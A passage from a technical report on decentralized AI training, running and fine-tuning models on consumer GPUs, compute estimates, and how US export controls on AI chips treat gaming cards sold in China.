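2. Each trains alone on its own text for H steps and ends up with different parameters, θ_r.
3. Each calculates its total change, Δ_r = θ − θ_r.
4. The participants average these changes and use the result to update the shared model.

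In the simplest version, the update is θ_new = θ − α × average(Δ_r), where α scales the update. The participants communicate once per round of H training steps, so with H = 500 the 37-minute exchange averages 4.5 seconds per step. According to Epoch AI, performance fell only slightly at that setting in the original experiments.

Training becomes less efficient as more participants join, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges of updates. Epoch AI cites a study in which going from one participant to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued, a network of 10,000 would need about six times as much compute as a data center to train an equally good model. This is a simple extrapolation that nobody has tested.

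Later methods also shrink each exchange. Quantization sends each number with less precision, such as 4 bits instead of 32, and sparsification sends only the largest changes. Participants usually keep a record of what they left out and add it to the next exchange, a technique called error feedback. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the cards spend less time waiting.

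*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model with a method called SparseLoCo. Out of every 4,096 changes to the model, each participant sends only the largest 64, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That takes 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 at 32 bits each. Participants exchange these updates every 30 steps. The run alternated 20 minutes of computing with an average of 70 seconds of communication, so its machines computed 94.5% of the time.

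The reported 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the stated connection limits of 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down. The compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbit/s. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take another ten minutes. The 70 seconds fit much better if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast. At the stated speeds, the machines would compute for only 60% to 67% of the time.

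Memory is another obstacle for home users. In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every participant trains a complete copy of the model. Training a model with 72 billion parameters takes about 1.15 terabytes of memory at the usual 16 bytes per parameter. Lidin and colleagues therefore connected data center servers over the internet, and expected each participant to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data center chips.

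### Splitting one model among many owners

Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research gave each machine only part of the model, dividing Pluralis-8B into seven pipeline stages. Each stage would normally have to send the next one 671 megabits for each 4,096-token text, but they designed the model so that this data can be represented with a hundredth as many numbers. Machines working on the same stage average 5% of their parameters in the background every 20 steps, so averaging all the parameters takes 400 steps.

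The network coped well with unreliable participants. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued even when many left at once. The run produced 63% as many tokens per unit of peak computing power as a conventional run on H100s. Its training loss ended only slightly above that of a shorter centralized run on the same data. The centralized run also compressed the model's internal data in the same way, so the loss comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines and links but not of compression.

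The participants' machines were very different from ordinary gaming PCs. To join, a machine needed 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of system memory, a download speed of 200 Mbit/s and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The median machine had 504 GB of system memory, which suggests that many contributors used servers, perhaps rented ones. Over the whole run, 55% of the machines had RTX 4090s or 5090s. By late June, that share had fallen to about 40% of connected machines, and the most common card was the L40S, a data center model.

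Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. It ran the first and last stages alone, and these accounted for 30% of the pooled peak rate. It ran four machines in each of the other five stages. The rates of the first and last stages match those of RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards. If Pluralis used the same cards in the other stages, it provided more than half of the pooled peak rate. Its own stages reached an MFU of 36% to 39%, compared with 19% to 22% in the stages it shared with contributors, partly because it deliberately kept spare capacity in the shared stages in case contributors left.

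Demand exceeded the run's limit of about 60 contributors at a time. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, and those at 404 of them never got in. This level of interest is encouraging for a run of this size, but 612 addresses is a very small number compared with Folding@home's 430,000 GPUs.

### The largest public runs and the frontier

The table compares four decentralized runs with Marin 535B-A23B, an open model that a single organization is training. The FLOP totals for Consilience and Covenant-72B are calculated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

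| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Hardware | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Data center: up to 112 H100s | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Almost certainly data center chips | Not published |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Data center: about 135 B200s | Computing 94.5% of the time, MFU a little over 20% |
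| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Mostly gaming and workstation cards, some L40S | MFU 24% |
| Marin 535B-A23B (began August 2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | Data center: 792 Blackwell GPUs | Not published |

Chips can spend most of their time computing and still have a low model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of their peak arithmetic rate that goes into useful work. Covenant-72B's chips rarely waited for the network, but the batch size and the 20-minute window imply an MFU of only a little over 20%. Consilience's hardware is inferred from the model's size, which required roughly 500 GB or more of memory for each complete copy.

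Of the four runs, the only one that used mainly gaming and workstation cards was also the smallest in total FLOP. Covenant-72B used about 15 times as many. Most runs "over the internet" link data center servers, so they are weak evidence about what home computers can do. Large companies may also link whole data centers, which is a separate case. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites.

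Marin is a useful benchmark because its developers publish its details. Its planned run would last about three months (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026) on 11 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU systems (Huxiu, *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*, 2026). This cluster is modest by industry standards, but the run would use nearly six times as much computation as Covenant-72B and almost 90 times as much as Pluralis-8B.

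In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4 (roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP). If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is around 5,000 times as much as was used to train Covenant-72B and 80,000 times as much as was used to train Pluralis-8B.

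Epoch AI also found that decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, fast enough to catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, though it doubts they will. Another 20-fold increase would have meant a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, and none of the runs above is close to that size.

Epoch AI expects assembling enough hardware to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth, and the formula at the start of this section supports that. Completing 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes 2.9 × 10^20 useful FLOP/s. If each GPU ran eight hours a day at 20% efficiency, 36% of the world's consumer GPUs would have to take part, including the many with 8 GB of memory or less. All the RTX 4090s and 5090s together would provide about 15% of the required FLOP/s.

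Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better. In this kind of training, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the model learns from the best ones. The attempts don't depend on one another, and the machines writing them can use a version of the model a few steps out of date. According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to train a 32-billion-parameter model this way, and generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model.

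## Running and fine-tuning models on consumer GPUs

Consumer GPUs suit inference better than training because one card can run a finished model without exchanging data with other cards. When a card serves a single user, its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and gaming cards are closer to data center chips in bandwidth than in arithmetic throughput. The world's consumer GPUs have about 90% as much combined memory bandwidth as all dedicated AI chips, but 28% as much FP16 throughput. However, only about 5% of the consumer GPUs' bandwidth is on cards that can comfortably hold a model with 27 billion parameters.

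### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates the length of each phase as the time the chip needs to do the arithmetic or the time it needs to move the data, whichever is longer.

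In prefill, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters from memory, because the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every token in the prompt. Each token requires about 2 FLOP per parameter. For a 30-billion-parameter model and an 8,000-token prompt, that is 4.8 × 10^14 FLOP, which takes at least 2.3 seconds on an RTX 5090 and half a second on an H100.

In decode the chip has to read the whole model again for every token it writes, so the ceiling for one user is

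tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 15 GB. The RTX 5090 can read all 15 GB about 119 times a second (1,792 GB/s ÷ 15 GB), and the H100 about 223 times (3,350 GB/s ÷ 15 GB). The table gives these limits for an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer.

| Chip | Prefill | Decode ceiling | Whole request |
|---|---|---|---|
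| RTX 4090 | 2.9 s | 67 tokens/s | 17.8 s |
| RTX 5090 | 2.3 s | 119 tokens/s | 10.7 s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1.0 s | 119 tokens/s | 9.3 s |
| H100 | 0.5 s | 223 tokens/s | 5.0 s |

The RTX 5090 has 21% of the H100's FP16 rate but takes only about twice as long to answer, because its arithmetic circuits are busy for just 0.3 of the 8.4 milliseconds that each token takes. Newer data center chips can generate tokens even faster. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists memory bandwidths of 4.8 TB/s for the H200 and 8 TB/s for the B200, which allow at most 320 and 533 tokens per second, respectively.

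Long prompts favor data center chips. Epoch AI also models coding-agent requests with 128,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Even without counting the extra arithmetic for attention, prefill would take 37 seconds on the RTX 5090 and 8 seconds on the H100, and the whole request would take almost four times as long on the RTX 5090.

Real systems run below these limits. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs on NVIDIA GPUs and found that the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic rate but only 30% of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure includes the time chips spend communicating with one another, so a single card should do better.

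Speculative decoding can make a card exceed the simple limit of one token per reading of the parameters. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations triple decode speed. The method uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, and a card with one user has plenty of it.

### Quantization

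At 16 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 GB, which is too large for any gaming card. Quantization shrinks a trained model by storing its parameters in fewer bits. A common 4-bit method divides the parameters into groups of 64, stores one 16-bit scale for each group and rounds every parameter to one of 16 levels. The scales add a quarter of a bit per parameter, and some layers usually stay at higher precision. In its study of models that run on one gaming card, Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter.

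Because decode speed depends on the bytes read, going from 16 bits to 4 also makes the maximum decode speed about four times as high. The card doesn't need a 4-bit arithmetic mode because it can convert the numbers back to 16 bits just before multiplying, so an RTX 3060 benefits as much as an RTX 5090. Rounding to 4 bits usually reduces accuracy only a little, but Epoch AI warns that more extreme quantization tends to reduce quality significantly.

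### The cache and the models that fit

A card also has to store the KV cache, the keys and values that the attention layers have calculated for earlier tokens. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token. Its size is

2 × layers × key-value heads × values per head × bytes per value × tokens.

Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 values each. At one byte per value, every token adds 131 kB to the key-value cache. The cache takes up 1.1 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens, 4.3 GB for 32,768 tokens, and 16.8 GB for 128,000 tokens, which is too much for an RTX 5090 that already holds 15 GB of parameters. The chip also reads the cache for every new token, so at 32,768 tokens the RTX 5090's maximum speed falls from 119 to 93 tokens per second.

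Epoch AI estimates that an RTX 4090 can run models with up to about 28 billion parameters and an RTX 5090 up to about 40 billion. These limits leave 6.6 GiB of memory for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GiB for software. That cache size is appropriate for older Llama models, in which every attention head stores its own keys and values, but it is more than six times what Qwen3-32B needs. Epoch AI also converts the RTX 4090's advertised 24 GB to 22.4 GiB, although graphics memory comes in binary sizes and the card has about 24 GiB. On the other hand, reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they finish, which raises Epoch AI's cache estimate to 15 GiB. The limits are reasonable for general use but too strict for short conversations.

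The table lists one open model for each common memory size, at 0.54 bytes per parameter.

| Graphics memory | Model | Parameters | 4-bit size | Left for cache and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 4.4 GB | 3.6 GB |
| 16 GB | gpt-oss-20B | 22 billion | 11.9 GB | 4.1 GB |
| 24 GB | Qwen 3.6 27B | 27 billion | 14.6 GB | 9.4 GB |
| 32 GB | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | 17.3 GB | 14.7 GB |

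Ahmad Osman, who spoke at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, runs Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from that year, on an RTX 3090, a card from 2020. He recalled that in mid-2025, GLM 4.5 Air, one of the first open models that could work inside the coding tool Claude Code, had needed four RTX 3090s or an RTX PRO 6000. A newer model still needs about as much memory for its parameters as an older model of the same size.

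### Keeping part of the model in system memory

A model that is slightly too large can still run if the PC keeps some of its layers in system memory and lets the main processor calculate them. The slower memory then dominates the time per token. Suppose an RTX 3060 holds 10 of the 15 GB and the other 5 GB stay in system memory, which a typical recent PC reads at about 90 GB/s. Each token takes

10 ÷ 360 + 5 ÷ 90 = 0.083 seconds,

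or 12 tokens per second. The third of the model in system memory accounts for two-thirds of the time.

Mixture-of-experts models lose much less speed when they run partly from system memory. They divide many of their layers into blocks, called experts, and use only a few experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, which take up 1.5 GB at 4 bits each. Even from system memory alone, a PC could read that much data 60 times a second, compared with 6 times for all the data in an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, so a PC with a gaming card and 64 GB of system memory can run it at a usable speed. Long prompts remain slow because different tokens use different experts, and the PC has to work through nearly all of them.

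Epoch AI's limits cover only models that fit entirely in graphics memory. The group acknowledges that this puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, because they perform worse than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters.

### How far home hardware lags behind the frontier

Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a single gaming card matched the best models of any kind after 6 to 12 months. It fitted a straight line to the best scores over time for leading open models within the size limits above, and another for frontier models. It then measured the average distance between the two lines.

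| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, users' votes between two answers | 12.4 months |

In July 2025, for example, EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

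The four measurements overlap, because the composite index includes both question sets. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular benchmarks, which would make the practical lag longer than the benchmarks suggest. The larger gap in users' votes is consistent with this warning, though style also affects votes. Home models were gaining 125 points a year in those votes and frontier models 80, so the gap was closing.

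The data ends in August 2025. For open models of any size, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index. Models that fit on a gaming card are a subset of these, so their lag on the same index can't be shorter than that of the best open models. According to AI Engineer, Osman forecasts that by late 2027 a model running on a 32 GB RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, a leading open model of 2026 that is far too large for the card. He calls the forecast conservative, but it is one practitioner's opinion rather than a fitted trend.

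### Why serving many users favors data center chips

A server can use the idle arithmetic capacity of the decode phase by batching, which means reading the parameters once and calculating the next token for many users at the same time. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) quotes official test results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. Total output rose about 60-fold, from 804 tokens per second with 5 simultaneous requests to 48,929 with 1,536, while each user's speed fell from 161 to 32 tokens per second.

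Every user in the batch needs a separate cache, so memory limits the size of the batch. With the 15 GB model, 1.1 GB of cache per user and 2 GB for software, an RTX 5090 has room for 14 users and an H100 for 58. Both chips then read almost their entire memory for each round of tokens:

- RTX 5090: 14 users ÷ 16.8 milliseconds ≈ 840 tokens per second
- H100: 58 users ÷ 23.1 milliseconds ≈ 2,500 tokens per second

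The H100 is 1.9 times as fast as the RTX 5090 with one user and three times as fast with a full batch. It also uses less electricity per token, under 0.3 joules at its rated 700 watts, compared with about 0.7 joules for the RTX 5090 at the 575 watts listed in Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026).

The gap is even wider for large models. Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on 72 linked GB200 chips. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input, total output keeps rising until the system serves about 870 users at once. The parameters alone take 500 GB at 4 bits, which would nearly fill 16 RTX 5090s and leave almost no room for the users' caches. Those cards would also have to exchange data over PCIe for every token.

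### Counting bandwidth instead of FLOP/s

If decode speed depends on bandwidth, a count of the world's inference capacity could add up bandwidth instead of FLOP/s. A rough estimate can reuse the groups of cards from the FLOP/s total. Typical specifications suggest an average of 180 GB/s for desktop boards from 2018, 240 for 2019 and 2020, 360 for 2021 to 2024, and 540 since 2025. Assuming half as much for notebook GPUs, the overall average is about 310 GB/s, between an RTX 4060 and an RTX 3060. The total is then

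425 million × 310 GB/s ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 bytes per second,

as much as 39 million H100s.

A B200 has about 2.5 times the FLOP/s of an H100 and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, so 44 million H100e of dedicated chips have roughly the bandwidth of 44 million H100s. That puts the total bandwidth of consumer GPUs at about 0.9 times that of dedicated chips. If the average bandwidth per consumer card is as uncertain as the average FLOP/s, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2.

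That share is probably falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the bandwidth of the world's dedicated chips has been growing 4.1-fold a year, faster than their arithmetic throughput, which has been growing 3.4-fold a year.

Measuring compute by memory bandwidth can also miss some chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq's chips have no separate high-bandwidth memory and instead read memory built into the chip at 150 TB/s. A count of ordinary memory bandwidth would record these chips as zero.

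For consumer GPUs, memory size matters much more, because bandwidth is of little use if the model doesn't fit. Nobody publishes how many cards have each amount of memory, so the middle rows of this table use the rough assumptions that 250 million GPUs have at least 8 GB and average 400 GB/s, and that 40 million have at least 16 GB and average 700 GB/s. The last row counts the RTX 3090s, 4090s and 5090s in the earlier estimate.

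| Graphics memory needed | GPUs | Bandwidth, million H100s | Relative to dedicated chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 425 million | 39 | 0.9 |
| 8 GB | 250 million | 30 | 0.7 |
| 16 GB | 40 million | 8 | 0.2 |
| 24 GB | 5.3 million | 1.9 | 0.04 |

Including workstation cards and AMD's 24 GB cards would raise the last row somewhat, and keeping mixture-of-experts models in system memory makes the cutoff less strict. But requiring 24 GB still excludes about 95% of the bandwidth. Consumer GPUs are a large part of the world's capacity for 8-billion-parameter models but a small part for 27-billion-parameter models.

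Memory size can act as a threshold in data centers too. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the GB300 delivered up to 2.31 times the GB200's performance per dollar, although the differences in arithmetic and bandwidth would suggest at most 1.25 times. SemiAnalysis attributes the larger gain to the GB300's larger memory, which allowed more efficient configurations.

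### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip links as well as FLOP/s. Epoch AI published this measure, the Inference Performance Index, on November 9, 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index uses NVIDIA's GB300 as its unit and models a fixed set of agentic workloads, in which a model works through long tasks with a lot of text in its cache.

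On these workloads, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. The links between GPUs account for part of the difference. A GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, even though both use the same generation of silicon. Li also applied the index to chip sales and found that the world's agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its 8-bit computing capacity.

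The index lowers consumer GPUs' share of compute, whereas bandwidth raises it. Even if gaming cards served agents as well as real H100s per H100e, which is generous given their small memories and slow links, the 12.2 million H100e of consumer GPUs would equal about 490,000 GB300s. Epoch AI estimates that 1.5 million GB300s already existed at the end of 2025. An estimate of the capacity for running large agents can therefore leave out consumer GPUs with little error, but an estimate of how many people could run a small model privately has to include them.

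### Fine-tuning with adapters

Full training needs 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this by leaving the original parameters unchanged. For each large matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product to the output:

y = Wx + (α ÷ r) × BAx

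Here r is the rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength of the change. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, but with r = 16 its adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington combined low-rank adapters with quantization in QLoRA. The method stores the model's original parameters at 4 bits and passes gradients through them to train only the adapters, which use 16 bits. The researchers could then fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB GPU. Fine-tuning a 33-billion-parameter model took less than 12 hours on a 24 GB gaming card.

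For Llama 3.1 8B, rank-16 adapters on all the main matrices have 42 million parameters. With a text of 4,096 tokens, fine-tuning needs roughly:

- 4.3 GB for the original parameters at 4 bits
- 0.7 GB for the adapters, their gradients and the optimizer, at 16 bytes per adapter parameter
- 1.1 GB for the stored input of each layer
- 3 to 5 GB for temporary results and software

The total of 9 to 11 GB fits on a 12 GB RTX 3060. An 8 GB card would need shorter texts or more offloading. Since August 2025, fine-tuning gpt-oss-20B with Unsloth, a popular fine-tuning library, has taken about 14 GB, which fits on a 16 GB card.

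Adapters save much more memory than computation. Skipping the gradients of the original parameters saves a third of the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, but recalculating activations cancels that saving. At 30% of their peak rates, an RTX 3060 would process about 160 tokens per second with the 8-billion-parameter model, and an RTX 5090 about 1,300. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens (20,000 examples of 500 tokens each) would take 17 hours on the RTX 3060 and two hours on the RTX 5090.

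Recent systems make even full fine-tuning feasible on gaming cards. With Yuan and colleagues' system, a single RTX 3090 could fine-tune all the parameters of a 14-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens in about eight hours. At the speed Schultheis and Alistarh reached on four RTX 4090s, the same job would take 21 minutes.

Adapters also reduce the amount of data that pooled home computers have to exchange. At 60 Mbit/s, uploading the full gradients of Llama 3.1 8B (16 GB) takes 36 minutes, while uploading only the gradients of its adapters (84 MB) takes 11 seconds.

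Whether adapters match full fine-tuning depends on the task and the amount of data. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that adapters at common ranks fell well short of full fine-tuning in programming and mathematics, although the models forgot less of what they already knew. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapters' capacity. A gaming card is therefore good enough for adapting a model to a particular style or job, but much less suited to teaching it a large new field.

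## How export controls treat gaming cards, and what China's use of them shows

US export rules for AI chips set a performance threshold that only two gaming cards exceed, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. NVIDIA needs a license or an exception to sell these two in China, but can generally sell slower gaming cards there without a license. Chinese buyers use gaming cards for AI, mostly for small and medium-sized jobs as far as the public evidence shows. They bought data center chips in large numbers when they could get them, even a model with a lower arithmetic rate than the RTX 4090.

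### How the RTX 4090 exceeds the limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. Its rule applied to chips that had a high arithmetic rate and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The RTX 4090 met the arithmetic threshold, but its PCIe connection reaches only 64 GB/s, so NVIDIA could still sell it in China. For Chinese customers, NVIDIA also made versions of its data center chips with slower links.

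A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote 3A090, the entry for advanced chips on the US control list. The new criteria ignore link speed. The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, and only dense rates count. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. The bit length is that of the numbers the chip multiplies, whether it keeps the running total in FP16 or FP32.

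The RTX 4090 performs 330.3 trillion operations per second at FP16 with FP16 accumulation, so its TPP is

330.3 × 16 = 5,285,

which is 10% above the limit of 4,800. Its 8-bit rate is twice as high and gives the same result. With FP32 accumulation, the calculation would give only 2,643.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. This measure makes it harder to avoid the limit by using several small, efficient chips instead of one large chip. The RTX 4090's chip measures about 609 square millimeters, so its density is 8.7. Data center chips fall under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry, if their TPP is at least 4,800, or if their TPP is at least 1,600 and their density is at least 5.92. A second part, 3A090.b, covers some chips with lower values.

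### The data center test

The treatment of most gaming cards depends on a third criterion, whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls under 3A090 only if it meets this criterion. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has checked more than 900 AI chip products against the three criteria. It notes that even a CPU would need a license if it exceeded the performance limits, regardless of what BIS intended.

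The table applies these criteria to seven products. The TPP and density figures are calculated from published specifications and approximate chip sizes.

| Product | Sold for | TPP | Performance density | Under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4060 | Gaming | 966 | 6.1 | No |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | 2,566 | 8.7 | No |
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 3,602 | 9.5 | No |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | Yes, exception possible |
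| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 8.9 | Yes, exception possible |
| L4 | Data centers | 1,936 | 6.6 | Yes |
| H100 | Data centers | 15,830 | 19.4 | Yes |

The L4 data center card and the RTX 4070 Ti gaming card use the same AD104 chip. The RTX 4070 Ti has higher TPP and performance density, but only the L4 needs an export license. For these two products, the license requirement depends entirely on how NVIDIA designed and sold the finished card.

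Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more can qualify for a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allows exports of 3A090 chips to China under this exception unless the chips meet the parameters of 3A090.a and are "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter". The exporter must notify BIS 25 days in advance, and BIS can then require a license application. According to *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*, BIS split the original exception in two in April 2024. The other half, ACA, covers countries not under a US arms embargo and requires no notification.

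### Gaming cards made for China

NVIDIA responded to the 2023 rule with gaming cards just below the limit. The RTX 4090 D, released at the end of that year, has 14,592 cores, 11% fewer than the RTX 4090, which lowers its TPP to about 4,707. A card below 4,800 needs no notification, so BIS has no chance to object. This is probably why NVIDIA designed a new model instead of relying on the exception.

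The RTX 5090 D followed in January 2025. It has as many cores as the RTX 5090, but NVIDIA lowered its advertised AI speed from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second. These are sparse 4-bit rates, so the TPP is

2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750.

NVIDIA could meet the limit without slowing down every kind of AI work. At FP16 with FP32 accumulation, the unrestricted RTX 5090 reaches 209.5 TFLOP/s, a TPP of 3,352, which is already below the limit. The RTX 5090 D also kept the full 32 GB of memory and 1,792 GB/s of bandwidth.

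In August 2025 NVIDIA replaced it in China with the RTX 5090 D V2, which has 24 GB of memory and 1,344 GB/s of bandwidth. Press reports that spring had described a new US limit of 1,400 GB/s for chips sold to China, which would explain the lower bandwidth. The V2 can generate at most three-quarters as many tokens per second as its predecessor, and it can't hold models as large. These reductions restrict home inference much more than the cut in TPP does.

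### The rules in late 2026

Three later changes affect what Chinese companies can buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. BIS now decides license applications for these chips case by case, whereas it previously presumed that it would deny them.

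The exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay orders from US customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and an independent US laboratory has to test samples of the chips before export.

Based on its specifications, an RTX 5090 would easily qualify under the new policy. But the policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped to China from other countries. Manufacturers assemble most graphics cards in Asia, so the policy suits expensive data center chips much better.

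In June 2026, BIS clarified that the 2023 license requirement also covers companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). This had been unclear because BIS had moved part of the requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from January 2025, and then stopped enforcing that rule.

The latest change concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as aligning the treatment of remote access more closely with the controls on physical shipments.

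According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a license since November 19 if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. That limit equals about 760 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s, and linked data centers count together toward it. The rule covers nearly everything in 3A090, so it appears to include gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-owned customers.

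The November rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including several license exceptions. NAC is older than that rule, so the repeal doesn't by itself remove NAC. BIS's online edition of the NAC section was last updated on November 1, 2024, and later rules may have changed some of the conditions.

Some US shops have added their own checks, though most gaming cards never face this much scrutiny. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026) reports that one customer said they had to promise that a PC with an RTX 5090 would stay in the country. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) reports that the retailer's paperwork follows federal guidance but does not appear to be a federal requirement.

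### Refitted cards

Erich Grunewald examined China's use of gaming cards in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The study concludes that Chinese organizations were probably already using US-designed gaming cards for small or moderate-sized AI jobs. It cites news reports of resellers stockpiling cards and of workshops rebuilding them to add memory or to fit servers better.

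By 2025, sellers in China were offering RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount. At 4 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 38 GB, so it fits on one of these cards but not on an ordinary RTX 4090. Server-style coolers also let several cards fit side by side.

These changes make a card more useful for AI without raising its peak FLOP/s, so a count based on FLOP/s would not reflect the improvement.

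The reports establish that a trade in refitted cards exists, but they are poor evidence of its size, because a photograph of a workshop or a listing in an online shop could fit a trade of a few thousand cards or a few hundred thousand. The number of refitted cards is unknown, and so is the share of China's gaming cards that run AI models. The global stock already includes refitted cards, as it does former mining cards.

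### Grunewald's forecasts

The IAPS study also asks how much AI computing power a determined buyer in China could assemble from gaming cards by 2035. Grunewald simulated three scenarios:

- **Baseline:** the buyer imports gaming cards legally and avoids provoking stricter controls. Grunewald considers this likely if US controls hold back Chinese chipmaking and the policy on gaming cards stays much the same.
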